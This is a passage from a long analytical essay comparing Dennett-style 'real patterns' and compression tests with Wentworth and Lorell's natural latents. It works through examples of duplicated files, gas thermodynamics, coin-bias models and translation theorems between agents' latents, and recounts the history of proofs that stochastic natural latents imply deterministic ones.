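| Six blocks of 200 MB | none |

In the last row, no information is common to all six blocks, so only a constant could meet the redundancy condition. But a constant does not mediate between the blocks, because they still come in identical pairs.

K(D) is about 600 MB in every row because the file is the same however the observer divides it. The same patterns also pass the compression test in every row. A1 is one of them, but it is a natural latent in only one row. Natural latents are therefore unique only relative to a division into parts, and the two conditions don't determine which division to use. For physical systems, distance might be a reason to prefer some divisions to others, but the order of digits in a file often depends only on how someone chose to store it.

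Unlike the compression test, the natural latent test also depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who knew A in advance would give it a probability of 1. All the entropies would then be zero, and a constant would be a natural latent even for the original two copies. K(D) would still be about 600 MB.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces the probabilities with program lengths. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In this version of the test, an observer describes each part with a string Λ, shared by all the parts, and a remainder specific to that part. The mediation condition requires that Λ and all the remainders together be about as short as possible. The redundancy condition requires that Λ and any one part's remainder together be about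 as short as the shortest description of that part.

If Λ is A, the remainders are empty, and 600 MB is enough for one copy or both, so A passes. If Λ is A1, each remainder must contain A2 and A3. One copy takes 600 MB, as the redundancy condition requires, but both copies together take 200 + 400 + 400 = 1,000 MB, so mediation fails.

The essay's example is a customer and a bartender who need to mean the same thing by "one of those". The essay assumes that they already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which it calls "our most egregious simplification of the problem". It also assumes that they use the same Turing machine, which amounts to assuming the same programming language. Removing the probabilities therefore introduces the dependence on language that affects the compression test, and the dependence on how the scene is divided into parts remains.

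### How much the programming language matters

Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to some computer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) writes it as K_U(x), where U is the chosen universal computer, and notes that this complexity is never much more than the length of x, because a program can contain x and print it.

A string's complexity can differ by only a limited amount between two languages, because an interpreter for each can be written in the other. A short JavaScript program for D can be turned into a Python program by adding a JavaScript interpreter written in Python. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program, so if it is 1 MB, the Python complexity of any string is at most 1 MB more than its JavaScript complexity.

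For D, this is less than 0.2% of the total, far too little to affect the difference between 600 MB and 400 MB. But describing Dennett's frame A in terms of bars saves only about 115 bits, so an interpreter of a few hundred bits could outweigh that saving.

The choice of language has little effect on how compressible long data are only if nobody designs the language around them. *Composition as pattern* (Petersen, 2018) uses compressibility to decide when a group of things makes up a single object, and it shows how to compress any finite string to one bit. The method is to build a new computer by storing the string in an ordinary universal one. The new computer prints the stored string if the input begins with 1, and if the input begins with 0, it drops the 0 and runs the rest as usual. It is still universal, and every other string becomes at most 1 bit more complex.

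On a computer with D built in, K(D) is 1 bit. The guarantee about interpreters still holds, but an interpreter for this computer would have to contain D, so the constant is about 600 MB. The constant does not depend on the data once both languages are fixed, but here someone chose the language after seeing the data.

To rule out computers like this, Petersen cites the standard textbook's advice to use one whose number of states times its number of symbols is less than 30. A computer that small has no room for D. Petersen is tempted to say that small computers are more natural than doctored ones, in the way that "green" is a more natural term than one that means green until some date and blue afterwards. Petersen's more modest defence is that compressibility is relative to a computer as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. We can always state the frame, and one computer can always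 emulate another to check what is compressible for the other.

McAllister would presumably call a preference for small computers a convention. That seems fair, but the convention makes almost no difference for a dataset as large as D, since ordinary languages need only short interpreters for one another. The natural latent test in its original form doesn't depend on the language, because swapping 0s and 1s, or converting each part losslessly to another file format, leaves all the entropies unchanged.

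The constant does cause some trouble for Suñé and Martínez's repair, which requires two complexities to be exactly equal. A change of language can shift each by a few bits, so it makes sense to require only that they be nearly equal. But then A1 is dispensable in favour of A1 without its last digit, which is simpler and almost as informative, and that string is dispensable in favour of a still shorter one. We could prevent this by also requiring the replacement to be simpler by more than the margin allowed for "nearly equal". A1 would then be indispensable, but so would A1 with a few digits of padding. The margin is unimportant when the padding is 200 MB, but with short strings the observer's choice of margin could determine which patterns are real.

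### Data made to order

D is an artificial dataset, and Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that artificial datasets can make any string a real pattern. If we write any random string P twice, P is indispensable for describing the result, so it is real by their definition. They conclude that definitions like theirs are interesting only if the datasets come from the world through empirical research. They consider the question of which datasets qualify central to any theory that follows Dennett, but they leave a fuller account for another occasion.

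The natural latent test has the same problem. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, two pictures contain the same green lines, and the lines are a natural latent because they are all that the pictures have in common. It does not matter what the lines depict, so anyone can create a natural latent by copying a scribble from one sheet of paper to another. The result is correct, since the two sheets do share the scribble, just as D does contain P twice. But an observer who is free to choose the data can make almost anything pass either test, and requiring data from the world only partly removes that freedom. Scientists still decide what to measure, and with the natural latent test they also decide which measurements to group as a part.

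## Gas in a box

Both traditions treat a gas as a model case. Unlike with a file of random digits, there is some basis for dividing a gas into parts one way rather than another, because its molecules push mainly on their neighbours.

Physicists can describe a gas by its microstate or its macrostate. A microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule. David Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box a few centimetres across that holds about 10²⁴ atoms, so its microstate consists of about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. A macrostate gives only a few overall quantities, such as energy, volume and the number of molecules, and covers every microstate with those values.

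### Collisions and lost information

John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, begins its case for energy with how molecules collide. If two round molecules meet slightly off the expected line, they leave at a noticeably different angle, and the error grows before they hit anything else. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. The effect is more extreme in air, because molecules travel nearly 200 times their own diameter between collisions, which gives small errors in angle more room to grow, and each molecule collides several billion times a second.

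No instrument can measure a molecule's position exactly, and within a tiny fraction of a second, even very precise measurements no longer help predict where a particular molecule will be. But the total energy in an insulated box stays constant, because when two molecules collide, one gains the energy that the other loses. An observer who knows the total energy to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% tomorrow. The number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay constant.

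The best available forecast therefore uses those three numbers and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. It predicts that the molecules' speeds follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, whose width depends on the temperature. For an observer who knows the volume and the number of molecules, temperature and energy carry the same information.

A short essay, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, explains where the rest of the information goes. It treats each position and velocity as a long decimal, of which the observer knows only the first digits. As the molecules collide, digits further and further back begin to affect the large-scale motion. The observer's original measurements still carry information about the later state, but mostly about how the leading digits relate to those further back. Similarly, someone who learns only that two hidden coins landed the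 same way up has one bit of information about the pair and none about either coin.

The essay compares the gas to a random function that takes a million binary digits and returns one, where a separate coin toss sets the answer for each possible input. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the digits has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the answer. Almost all functions of many inputs are this sensitive. Total energy is an exception because it is a sum of small contributions from each molecule, so small errors in the inputs cause only a small error in the total.

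### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) generalizes the argument using the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can decrease along the line but never increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, each player passes on nearly all the information that remains.

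Perfect transmission requires some feature of each message to match a feature of the next with certainty. If every player garbles the words but keeps the length, only the length reaches the end of the line. Informally, the theorem is that conserved quantities carry whatever information survives many steps. In a gas, the "messages" are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, they are the layers of air.

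The match has to be perfect only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut is off by about a millimetre. After many generations, a single piece may be a poor guide to the original length, but the average of all the pieces is typically within about a millimetre of it. No quantity passes exactly from one generation to the next, but the change in the average tends to shrink toward zero.

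The theorem establishes less than the gas example might suggest. A comment published with it argues that the mathematics is close to a tautology, because the "conserved quantity" can be whatever the latest message implies about the probabilities of the original one. The proof doesn't show that this quantity is simple, like energy, that there are only a few conserved quantities, or how many steps it takes for everything else to disappear. The Topos Institute's slides on the same theory, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, present it as an empirical finding that short summaries are often enough to make predictions about distant things.

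The theorem also needs something to destroy information. If an isolated gas followed Newton's laws exactly, each complete snapshot would determine the next, so no information about the initial microstate would ever be lost. Wentworth's argument relies on quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. The limited precision of an observer's instruments has a similar effect, but then the loss depends partly on the observer.

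### Temperature in separate chunks

The natural latent test also applies to a gas at a single moment, with regions of the box as the parts. A cubic micrometre of argon at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 25 million atoms. Their average kinetic energy gives the temperature of the whole gas to within about 0.05 degrees, so temperature approximately meets the redundancy condition. An estimate based on a single atom's energy would typically be off by about 80%.

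Temperature also mediates between well-separated chunks, which means that someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the atoms in one corner from the atoms in another. If the observer doesn't know the density of the gas, the natural latent has to include that too, since every chunk also reveals the density.

The chunks need to be small compared with the box. If the latent variable is the exact total energy of an insulated box and the observer divides the box into halves, the energy of one half determines the energy of the other, so the mediation condition fails badly. With a thousand equal chunks, any two share less than a millionth of a bit of information about each other's energy, given the total. The division into parts therefore matters here too, although a wide range of divisions give the same answer.

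Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism is a precedent for this approach to objectivity. In this theory, a property of an object is objective if its environment contains many copies of a record of that property. Different observers can then read different copies without disturbing the object. For example, people on opposite sides of a room agree on where a chair is because each of them sees different photons that bounced off it. Zurek counts the fragments of the environment that each provide nearly all the available information about the property. Chris Fields objects that this count presupposes a division of the environment into fragments, which quantum theory does not supply. The natural latent test also presupposes a division that it does not supply.

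### An observer with other senses

Wentworth calls the account of the gas "territory-first" because it is mostly about the physics of the gas, not the mind that studies it. On this view, energy, volume and the number of molecules sum up everything that helps predict the gas more than a short time ahead, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

But a macrostate is a group of microstates, and there are endless ways to group them. Grouping them by pressure is one. An observer who cared only about whether one marked molecule was in the left half of the box would group them by that instead, and could not tell from the pressure which group the gas was in.

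Wentworth replies that observers cannot track just any grouping. Their observations determine what they can distinguish, and they can only choose which of that information to discard. Chaos makes earlier measurements of the marked molecule useless for predicting its later position, so the usual macroscopic quantities are still as good a summary as any. They imply that the molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the box. An observer who cared only about some digit far past the decimal point in the molecule's position could not predict it at all, and would have no use for any abstraction.

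This reply makes the abstraction depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth accepts that. Observers with different senses start from different observations, and the best summary of one set may not be the best summary of another. Neon gas, for example, is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, neon-20 and neon-22, whose atoms differ in mass. An observer with only a pressure gauge would track the total number of atoms, while one who could also weigh atoms would track the number of atoms of each isotope, and both of those numbers are conserved.

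Wentworth maintains that such differences matter less for capable observers, because they can extend their senses. People cannot see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. Physicists did not know that neon had two isotopes until J. J. Thomson separated them with electric and magnetic fields in about 1913. Wentworth also argues that general knowledge is useful for some goals. If players will learn how to win a game only near the end, they have good reason to gather widely useful information in the meantime and to be able to pick up new abstractions when needed. Two agents like this might start with different concepts, but each could learn the other's.

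That seems plausible for the number of neon isotopes, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. But it is a claim about what capable agents do, which the physics of the gas cannot establish. It also shows only that an agent could learn an abstraction, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that agents will use it. Whether they do may depend on their goals, as a pixel game illustrates below.

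### Is coarse-graining a choice?

A related objection comes from the foundations of statistical mechanics, the theory that connects microstates to quantities like temperature. Wallace calls the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics "hugely controversial", though many philosophers treat it as the textbook example of a successful reduction.

Ludwig Boltzmann's version of entropy measures how many microstates a macrostate contains. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so every macrostate of a gas contains infinitely many microstates. To get a finite number, physicists divide the space of possible microstates into small cells and count the cells, which is called coarse-graining. The difficulty is that classical mechanics does not determine the size or shape of the cells.

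Coarse-graining also affects whether information is lost. If physicists calculate entropy from the exact probabilities of the microstates, it stays constant as an isolated gas evolves. Entropy grows only if they average the probabilities over cells. So a critic can argue that the loss of information, on which the case for energy depends, comes from the description rather than the gas.

The choice of cell size poses little problem for the argument from chaos. Halving the width of every cell in each direction adds 6N bits to the entropy of every macrostate of a gas of N molecules, so the differences in entropy between macrostates stay the same. The conserved quantities don't change either. Because errors grow exponentially, each tenfold improvement in precision lets an observer predict individual molecules for only slightly longer. Quantum mechanics also provides a standard size for the cells.

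The shape of the cells is harder to justify. If the gas is isolated and follows Newton's laws exactly, its present microstate determines whether a marked molecule was in the left half of the box an hour ago. A physicist could therefore group present microstates into those that imply "left" and those that imply "right". An observer who could perceive which group the gas was in would have information that survived an hour of collisions but is not part of the energy, volume or number of molecules.

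No realistic instrument could do this for a gas, because the two groups are so finely intermingled that the slightest error would mix them up. Physicists can do something similar in simpler systems. In a spin echo experiment, the magnetism of a sample fades as its atomic nuclei drift out of step. A radio pulse then makes them drift back into step, and the magnetism returns. The information was still in the sample after the magnetism faded, but an ordinary measurement of the magnetism would not have shown it.

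So chaos makes energy the natural choice only for observers whose instruments respond to ordinary positions and velocities. There is a physical reason to expect this of any observer, since instruments work through forces that act between nearby things. *The Telephone Theorem* also relies on this locality, because it makes information pass through intermediate layers. Locality is a fact about the world, as chaos is, but the argument needs both. It rules out strange coarse-grainings because no instrument could detect them, not because they are mathematically defective.

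The timescale also has to be specified, because the best abstraction depends on it. At room temperature, a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a box for years with almost no change in the number of molecules of each. After a spark, they react to form water, and only the numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms stay the same. Over much shorter periods, describing a gas that is warmer at one end than the other takes more than three numbers, because the temperature difference needs time to even out. This dependence on timescale is similar to Ladyman's view that what exists depends on scale. It need not make the abstraction subjective, because any two observers who ask about the same timescale should get the same answer.

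McAllister would probably object that the argument takes molecules for granted, when a criterion should not assume what the world contains. The objection seems fair against the explanation from chaos, but the natural latent test itself requires no knowledge of molecules. An observer with several thermometers could find that they agree, and that each adds almost no information once the shared temperature is known.

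### Does temperature compress the gas?

The compression test gives a less clear result. A temperature takes perhaps 30 bits to state, while the microstate of Wallace's box would take about 2 × 10²⁶ bits at 32 bits per number. Temperature discards almost all of this information, so it is not a lossless compression of the microstate.

The temperature can still form part of an exact description of the gas, just as the bar-code rule did for Dennett's frames. A sender who states the temperature can use short codes for common velocities and longer codes for rare ones. If the item-by-item list allows for velocities up to ten times the typical value in each direction, this code saves about 7 of the 192 bits per molecule. A code designed for twice the true temperature would use about 0.4 more bits per molecule than the right code, which over the whole box adds up to far more than the 30 bits needed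 to state the temperature.

Temperature is therefore a real pattern in the microstate by Dennett's criterion. But more than 96% of the description remains, and no scientist who uses temperature writes that remainder down. Making an exact list of velocities slightly shorter has little to do with why temperature is useful.

Some defenders of real patterns use a looser notion of compression. Gładziejewski describes pressure as compressing vast amounts of information about the velocities of individual molecules. The Santa Fe Institute compares Dennett's idea to JPEG files, which keep the essential features of a photograph. JPEG compression is normally lossy, and its designers could decide which details to drop because they knew what human eyes tend to miss. Someone also has to decide which features of a gas are essential.

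Dennett observed that high-level models of a system are much simpler than low-level ones and concluded that the high-level models compress the system's fine-grained behavior. Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the way data scientists work complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, shows how the two can differ. It relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law compresses a chemist's table of gauge readings very well, because each reading can be calculated from the others. But the table contains no data about individual molecules, so the law's success is direct evidence only of a pattern in the gauge readings. Showing that the microstates have a corresponding pattern takes a further argument.

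### Prediction at a level

Ladyman and Wallace both put more weight on prediction. For Ladyman, something is a real pattern if it is indispensable to generalizations that predict and explain how the world behaves, including in new cases. The gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with about 10²³ degrees of freedom fairly well, without having to recover the microstate. Under Boyle's law, for example, pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, but the law is approximate and holds only if the volume changes slowly.

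Ladyman also denies that pressure is identical to any microstate. Pressure is an average over a region and a short time, and it can move a piston, which a set of instantaneous microstates cannot do.

Wallace calls a similar principle "Dennett's Criterion". A large-scale object is a pattern, and whether it is real depends on how useful theories that include it are, especially for explanation and reliable prediction. In Wallace's box, the low-level theory describes separate atoms in empty space. The high-level theory describes a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. For Wallace, the fluid is a pattern in how the atoms behave. It is not simply the sum of the atoms, since the fluid is continuous and the collection of atoms is mostly empty space.

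Wallace responds to the worry that "useful" depends on the observer by separating the mathematics from the description in words. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid flow from the equations for atoms, given some assumptions about the initial state. The derivation shows that a small set of quantities approximately follows its own laws, so physicists can predict them without tracking the rest. Wallace regards this as a mathematical fact, not a pragmatic one.

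The choice of words is partly pragmatic. One physicist might treat density as basic and calculate the mass of each region from it, while another does the reverse. Their equations are the same, and Wallace sees no further fact about which physicist is right. Observers have less freedom here than in the dispute between Jones and Brown, because a set of quantities either has nearly self-contained laws or does not. They still have to decide how much error "nearly" allows.

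Wallace's requirement also applies when the box is not divided into regions. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the most slowly varying waves in the distribution of particles, each of which extends across the whole box. An observer who looked only for information that separate chunks share could miss these waves, since a wave can make one chunk denser and another less dense.

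Wallace's approach starts from a high-level theory that physicists already have or can derive, whereas the natural latent test is meant to help find the right quantities. Wentworth acknowledges that the test may identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveals little about how they are related. For a gas, it can pick out temperature and density, but it does not yield PV = nRT. Wentworth lists the general form of such laws, and how to derive them efficiently from low-level physics, among the main unsolved problems in the theory of natural abstractions.

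## Two agents modelling the same coin

Alice and Bob both predict the flips of a bent coin. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, while Bob uses a large neural network. Whenever they try to bet against each other, they offer the same odds. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes a pair like this, with a die instead of a coin, and considers what Alice can work out about the inside of Bob's network without knowing how he trained it. In the gas example, chaos and locality helped explain why two observers might track the same quantities, but here the agents share only their predictions.

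### Mediators and recoverable latents

A latent variable is a mediator if it satisfies the mediation condition, and a recoverable latent if it satisfies the redundancy condition. A natural latent is both. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any recoverable latent, even if the two come from different models.

Let Λ be a mediator between X₁ and X₂, and let R be a recoverable latent. An observer can work out R from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so R is information the two parts share. Once Λ is known, the parts share no further information, so anyone who knows Λ must also know R.

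The same argument in symbols starts from R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the calculations that recover R from each part:

H(R|Λ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

The first step holds because the uncertainty in a quantity equals the information that two copies of it share. The second step holds because calculating something from each part cannot create shared information. The last step is the mediation condition.

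If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

If the mediation error is ε_med and the recovery error for each part is at most ε_red, then the uncertainty about R is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

Three results follow for a natural latent N:

- N is the smallest mediator. Since N is recoverable, every other mediator determines it, and so contains at least as much information.
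- N is the largest recoverable latent. Since N is a mediator, it determines every other recoverable latent.
- N is unique up to relabelling. If there are two natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other.

For example, suppose a network predicts the rolls of a die, and some of its activations track only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Suppose also that each batch of rolls is enough to estimate those activations. The die's full bias determines them, but many different biases would produce the same activations.

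Uniqueness up to relabelling doesn't settle which abilities are more objective in the case of the two psychologists, who explained the same test scores with different pairs of abilities. If each part is a long set of tests that measures verbal and mathematical ability separately, the pair (v, m) is approximately a natural latent. So is the pair (g, t), because it is a relabelling of (v, m), and the theorem doesn't single out any one ability from either pair. The natural latent changes with the parts. It is verbal ability if the parts are two long verbal tests, and general ability if they are two tests that each report only a combined score for words and numbers. Which ability is more objective therefore depends on which parts are compared.

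### Guaranteed translation

Now suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent is a mediator in that agent's model. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's.

Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂. Bob can do the same calculations in his model, and the two results agree there because he makes the same predictions as Alice. Bob's mediator therefore determines Alice's latent. Alice's latent may not determine Bob's, because his may contain extra information. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

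Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which is trivially a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, so it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too, which gives the redundancy condition. Alice's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it is natural. Without that assumption, a constant would also qualify, since it is a function of anything.

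The converse is a worst-case result that allows for a Bob who memorizes the first thousand flips and has no other concept of the coin. Two agents with similar brains or similar training might share many latents that fail the natural latent conditions. So when a latent fails those conditions, translation is not guaranteed, but it may still succeed.

### A thousand flips and a thousand more

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the mediator theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, records the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Each median shows which side came up more often in that set of flips.

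The bias is an exact mediator, as it was for die rolls. The median of the first batch is approximately recoverable, since an agent who saw that batch knows the median exactly, and an agent who saw only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

A rough argument gives nearly the same number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03. If the bias is further than that from one half, the two medians are almost certainly the same. About 6% of the possible biases are closer, and for those the first median is almost as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

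The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The factor of 2 allows for a recovery error of 0.058 bits from each batch, but the error from the first batch is zero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

Neither variable in this example is a good natural latent. The median is easy to recover but explains little of what the batches share, and no finite batch can reveal the exact bias. Other summaries of the first batch fall between these extremes. The following figures use standard approximations for the same coin:

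| Summary of the first batch | Unknown after seeing only the second batch (bits) | Still shared by the batches given the summary (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 3.9 |
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads to the nearest 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

No row has both errors near zero. Rounding the share of heads to the nearest 10% is a reasonable compromise, but its errors are a substantial part of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. Each doubling of the batch length adds about half a bit of shared information, while the errors stay about the same if the observer rounds more finely to match. Longer batches therefore make the errors smaller only relative to the shared information, which is about 8.9 bits for batches of a million flips. It is fair to call the bias an approximate natural latent if "approximate" means that the errors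 are small compared with the shared information, but not if it means that both errors can be brought as close to zero as one likes.

### Why batches work better than single flips

Before any flips, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side the coin favours. A single flip reduces this to 0.81 bits, and a batch of 1,000 reduces it to about 0.04. If each flip counts as a separate part, even this crude fact about the bias fails the redundancy condition badly.

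A weaker form of the condition requires only that an observer can recover the latent from all but one of the parts. The bias of a die nearly meets this condition, because any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. But the bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove for this case grows with the number of parts, so it is weak for 1,000 rolls. Treating the two batches of 500 as the parts gives a much better bound, because there are only two of them and each is informative.

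Grouping flips can hide structure, though, because mediation between two batches doesn't constrain the flips within a batch. If the person flipping the coin had copied each flip in the first batch from the one before, an observer who compared whole batches could miss it. The observer has to make the batches large enough to reveal the latent but small enough not to hide structure of interest.

### What the agents must already agree on

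The translation theorem assumes that the agents agree on their predictions and on the division into parts, and that each agent's latent is a mediator.

The agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. They may have learned from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world. Their predictions can also be wrong, because the mediation condition applies to each agent's model, not to the coin itself. The theorem still applies if Alice and Bob both wrongly believe that the bias never changes. Translation between two agents therefore doesn't prove that their shared concept describes the world.

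Two agents can nearly agree on predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example with a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the message, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The message is a natural latent for the first agent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is a natural latent for the second to the same accuracy. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's predictions, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

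A reader replied that this may be how things should be, since one decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject. That seems right for the channel, because fifty bits is a lot of evidence and the agents hold opposite views about how the channel works. But the example rules out any general theorem that a small difference in predictions, measured this way, means a small difference in natural latents. People and AI systems never make exactly the same predictions, so applying the translation theorem to them takes some further argument. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* offers a partial remedy by giving a bound for one specially constructed latent, but the bound worsens as the number of parts grows.

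The theorem covers differences in observers' coding language best, because entropies don't depend on that language. It also tolerates some error in the latents, and the bound shows how the errors add up. It covers agents with different senses only if both still observe X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them. It doesn't cover agents that divide things into parts differently.

The role of goals is less clear. The theorem sets no condition on them, so Alice and Bob can want entirely different things. But it does require each of them to have a model that explains everything the two parts share, and an agent may have no reason to build one. For example, someone who will be paid only if the next flip is heads needs a good estimate of the bias, while someone paid the same either way can ignore the coin.

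### Having the information and using it

If Bob memorizes the first batch of flips, his latent determines the number of heads even if he has never counted them. The theorem would hold even if he stored the flips in encrypted form, because it concerns what his latent determines, not how easily anyone could calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to discover which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

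Alice can still use the theorem to test a network. Suppose a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first and second batches. If Alice has a latent that is natural over those batches, the activations must encode it, though they may encode other things too. If the activations are also recoverable from each batch, they encode that latent and nothing more about the flips, up to the errors. But the researcher has to find the activations first, and the theorem doesn't imply that the network has any that are easy to find.

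The proof also does not imply that Bob will use Alice's natural latent as a concept. One suggestion is that narrow channels favour the smallest mediator. Wentworth and Lorell add that a system that must keep reasoning well after losing any one input will tend to track information that many inputs carry, and the natural latent is the largest body of such information. Both suggestions are predictions about learners, and the proof does not depend on them.

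### Stochastic latents and a proof that failed

The conditions used so far define what Wentworth and Lorell elsewhere call a deterministic natural latent, which each part almost completely determines. Their earlier work used a weaker, stochastic definition, which keeps the mediation condition but replaces H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) with I(Λ; X₂|X₁) and I(Λ; X₁|X₂). One part may then leave a lot of uncertainty about Λ, as long as also seeing the other part would hardly reduce it.

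A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If you can learn nearly as much about the temperature from either sign as from both, temperature could be a stochastic natural latent, even though neither sign is enough to determine it exactly. The corresponding deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

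Under the deterministic definition, any batch of flips leaves infinite uncertainty about the coin's exact bias, because a real number has endlessly many digits. Under the stochastic definition, the error is only about half a bit. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains that a second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of an observer's estimate. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information however much data the observer already had, so longer batches don't remove the error.

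The same essay derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two parts:

I(Λ; X₁|X₂) + I(Λ; X₂|X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂|Λ)

The left side is the total recovery error. For the coin, the bias shares about 4.9 bits with all 2,000 flips, the two batches share about 3.9 bits with each other, and the last term is zero, so the total is 1 bit, half for each batch. A latent that left some of the shared information unexplained could reduce this error, but there is a limit. For two measurements that follow bell curves and agree almost perfectly, the largest of the mediation and recovery errors cannot fall below about a fifth of a bit.

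In the exact case, if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. The possible pairs of observations fall into separate blocks. X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and either one alone is enough to identify the block, so the block label is a deterministic natural latent. Attaching the result of an unrelated coin toss to the label makes it stochastic but adds no information about the observations.

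Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately and offered a $500 bounty for a proof. In August 2025 they announced their own proof, but it contained a fatal mistake. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found it after working through the proof for about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The proof turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps, each of which was supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple, but in one step the error could grow without limit.

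The failure did not affect the translation theorem, whose proof applies directly to deterministic latents. But it left open whether there were cases with only a stochastic natural latent, which the theorem would not cover. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for counterexamples. In the worst case they found, the total error of the best deterministic latent was about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but could not prove it.

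Lorell proved it in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, and announced the result in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The factor claimed in the withdrawn proof was 9. Further work soon reduced 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, and also showed that the factor must be at least 1.948, slightly worse than the numerical searches had suggested. Another contributor extended the result to any number of parts, with a bound that depends on that number. The first version of the extension covered only the weaker redundancy condition, in which an observer sees all the parts but one, but the contributor later corrected it to cover recovery from single parts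 too.

These factors are still too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so a factor of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with at most about 96 bits of error. A constant has just 3.9 bits of error, and the share of heads rounded to the nearest 10% has about 1.4. Lorell expects the true factor to be between 2 and 5, which would make the theorem informative here.

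A stronger version of the conjecture is false. It would require the deterministic latent to explain at least as much of the shared information as the stochastic one, while keeping its recovery error within a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. Suppose X₂ is a noisy copy of a single random bit, X₁, and a stochastic latent reveals X₁ one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank. This latent explains a thousandth of the information the parts share and has a thousandth of the recovery error of X₁ itself. A deterministic latent is either constant, and explains nothing, or has at least the recovery error of X₁, which is a thousand times larger than the stochastic latent's. The true version avoids this problem because it adds the errors together, and the constant's total error is almost as low as the stochastic latent's.

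### Equal lengths, different parts

Compression gives a different kind of agreement. Two shortest programs for the same data have the same length, up to a constant that depends only on the languages they are written in, but they may work differently.

Suppose 2,000 flips of the coin produce 1,400 heads. One program could store the number of heads, then the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads. There are 2,001 possible totals, so this takes log₂ 2,001 + log₂ C(2000, 1400) bits, or about 1,768.

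Another program could keep a running count instead of storing the total in advance. Before each flip, it gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) and uses a shorter code for whichever outcome is more probable. Multiplying its probabilities together still gives an ideal message length of exactly the same 1,768 bits.

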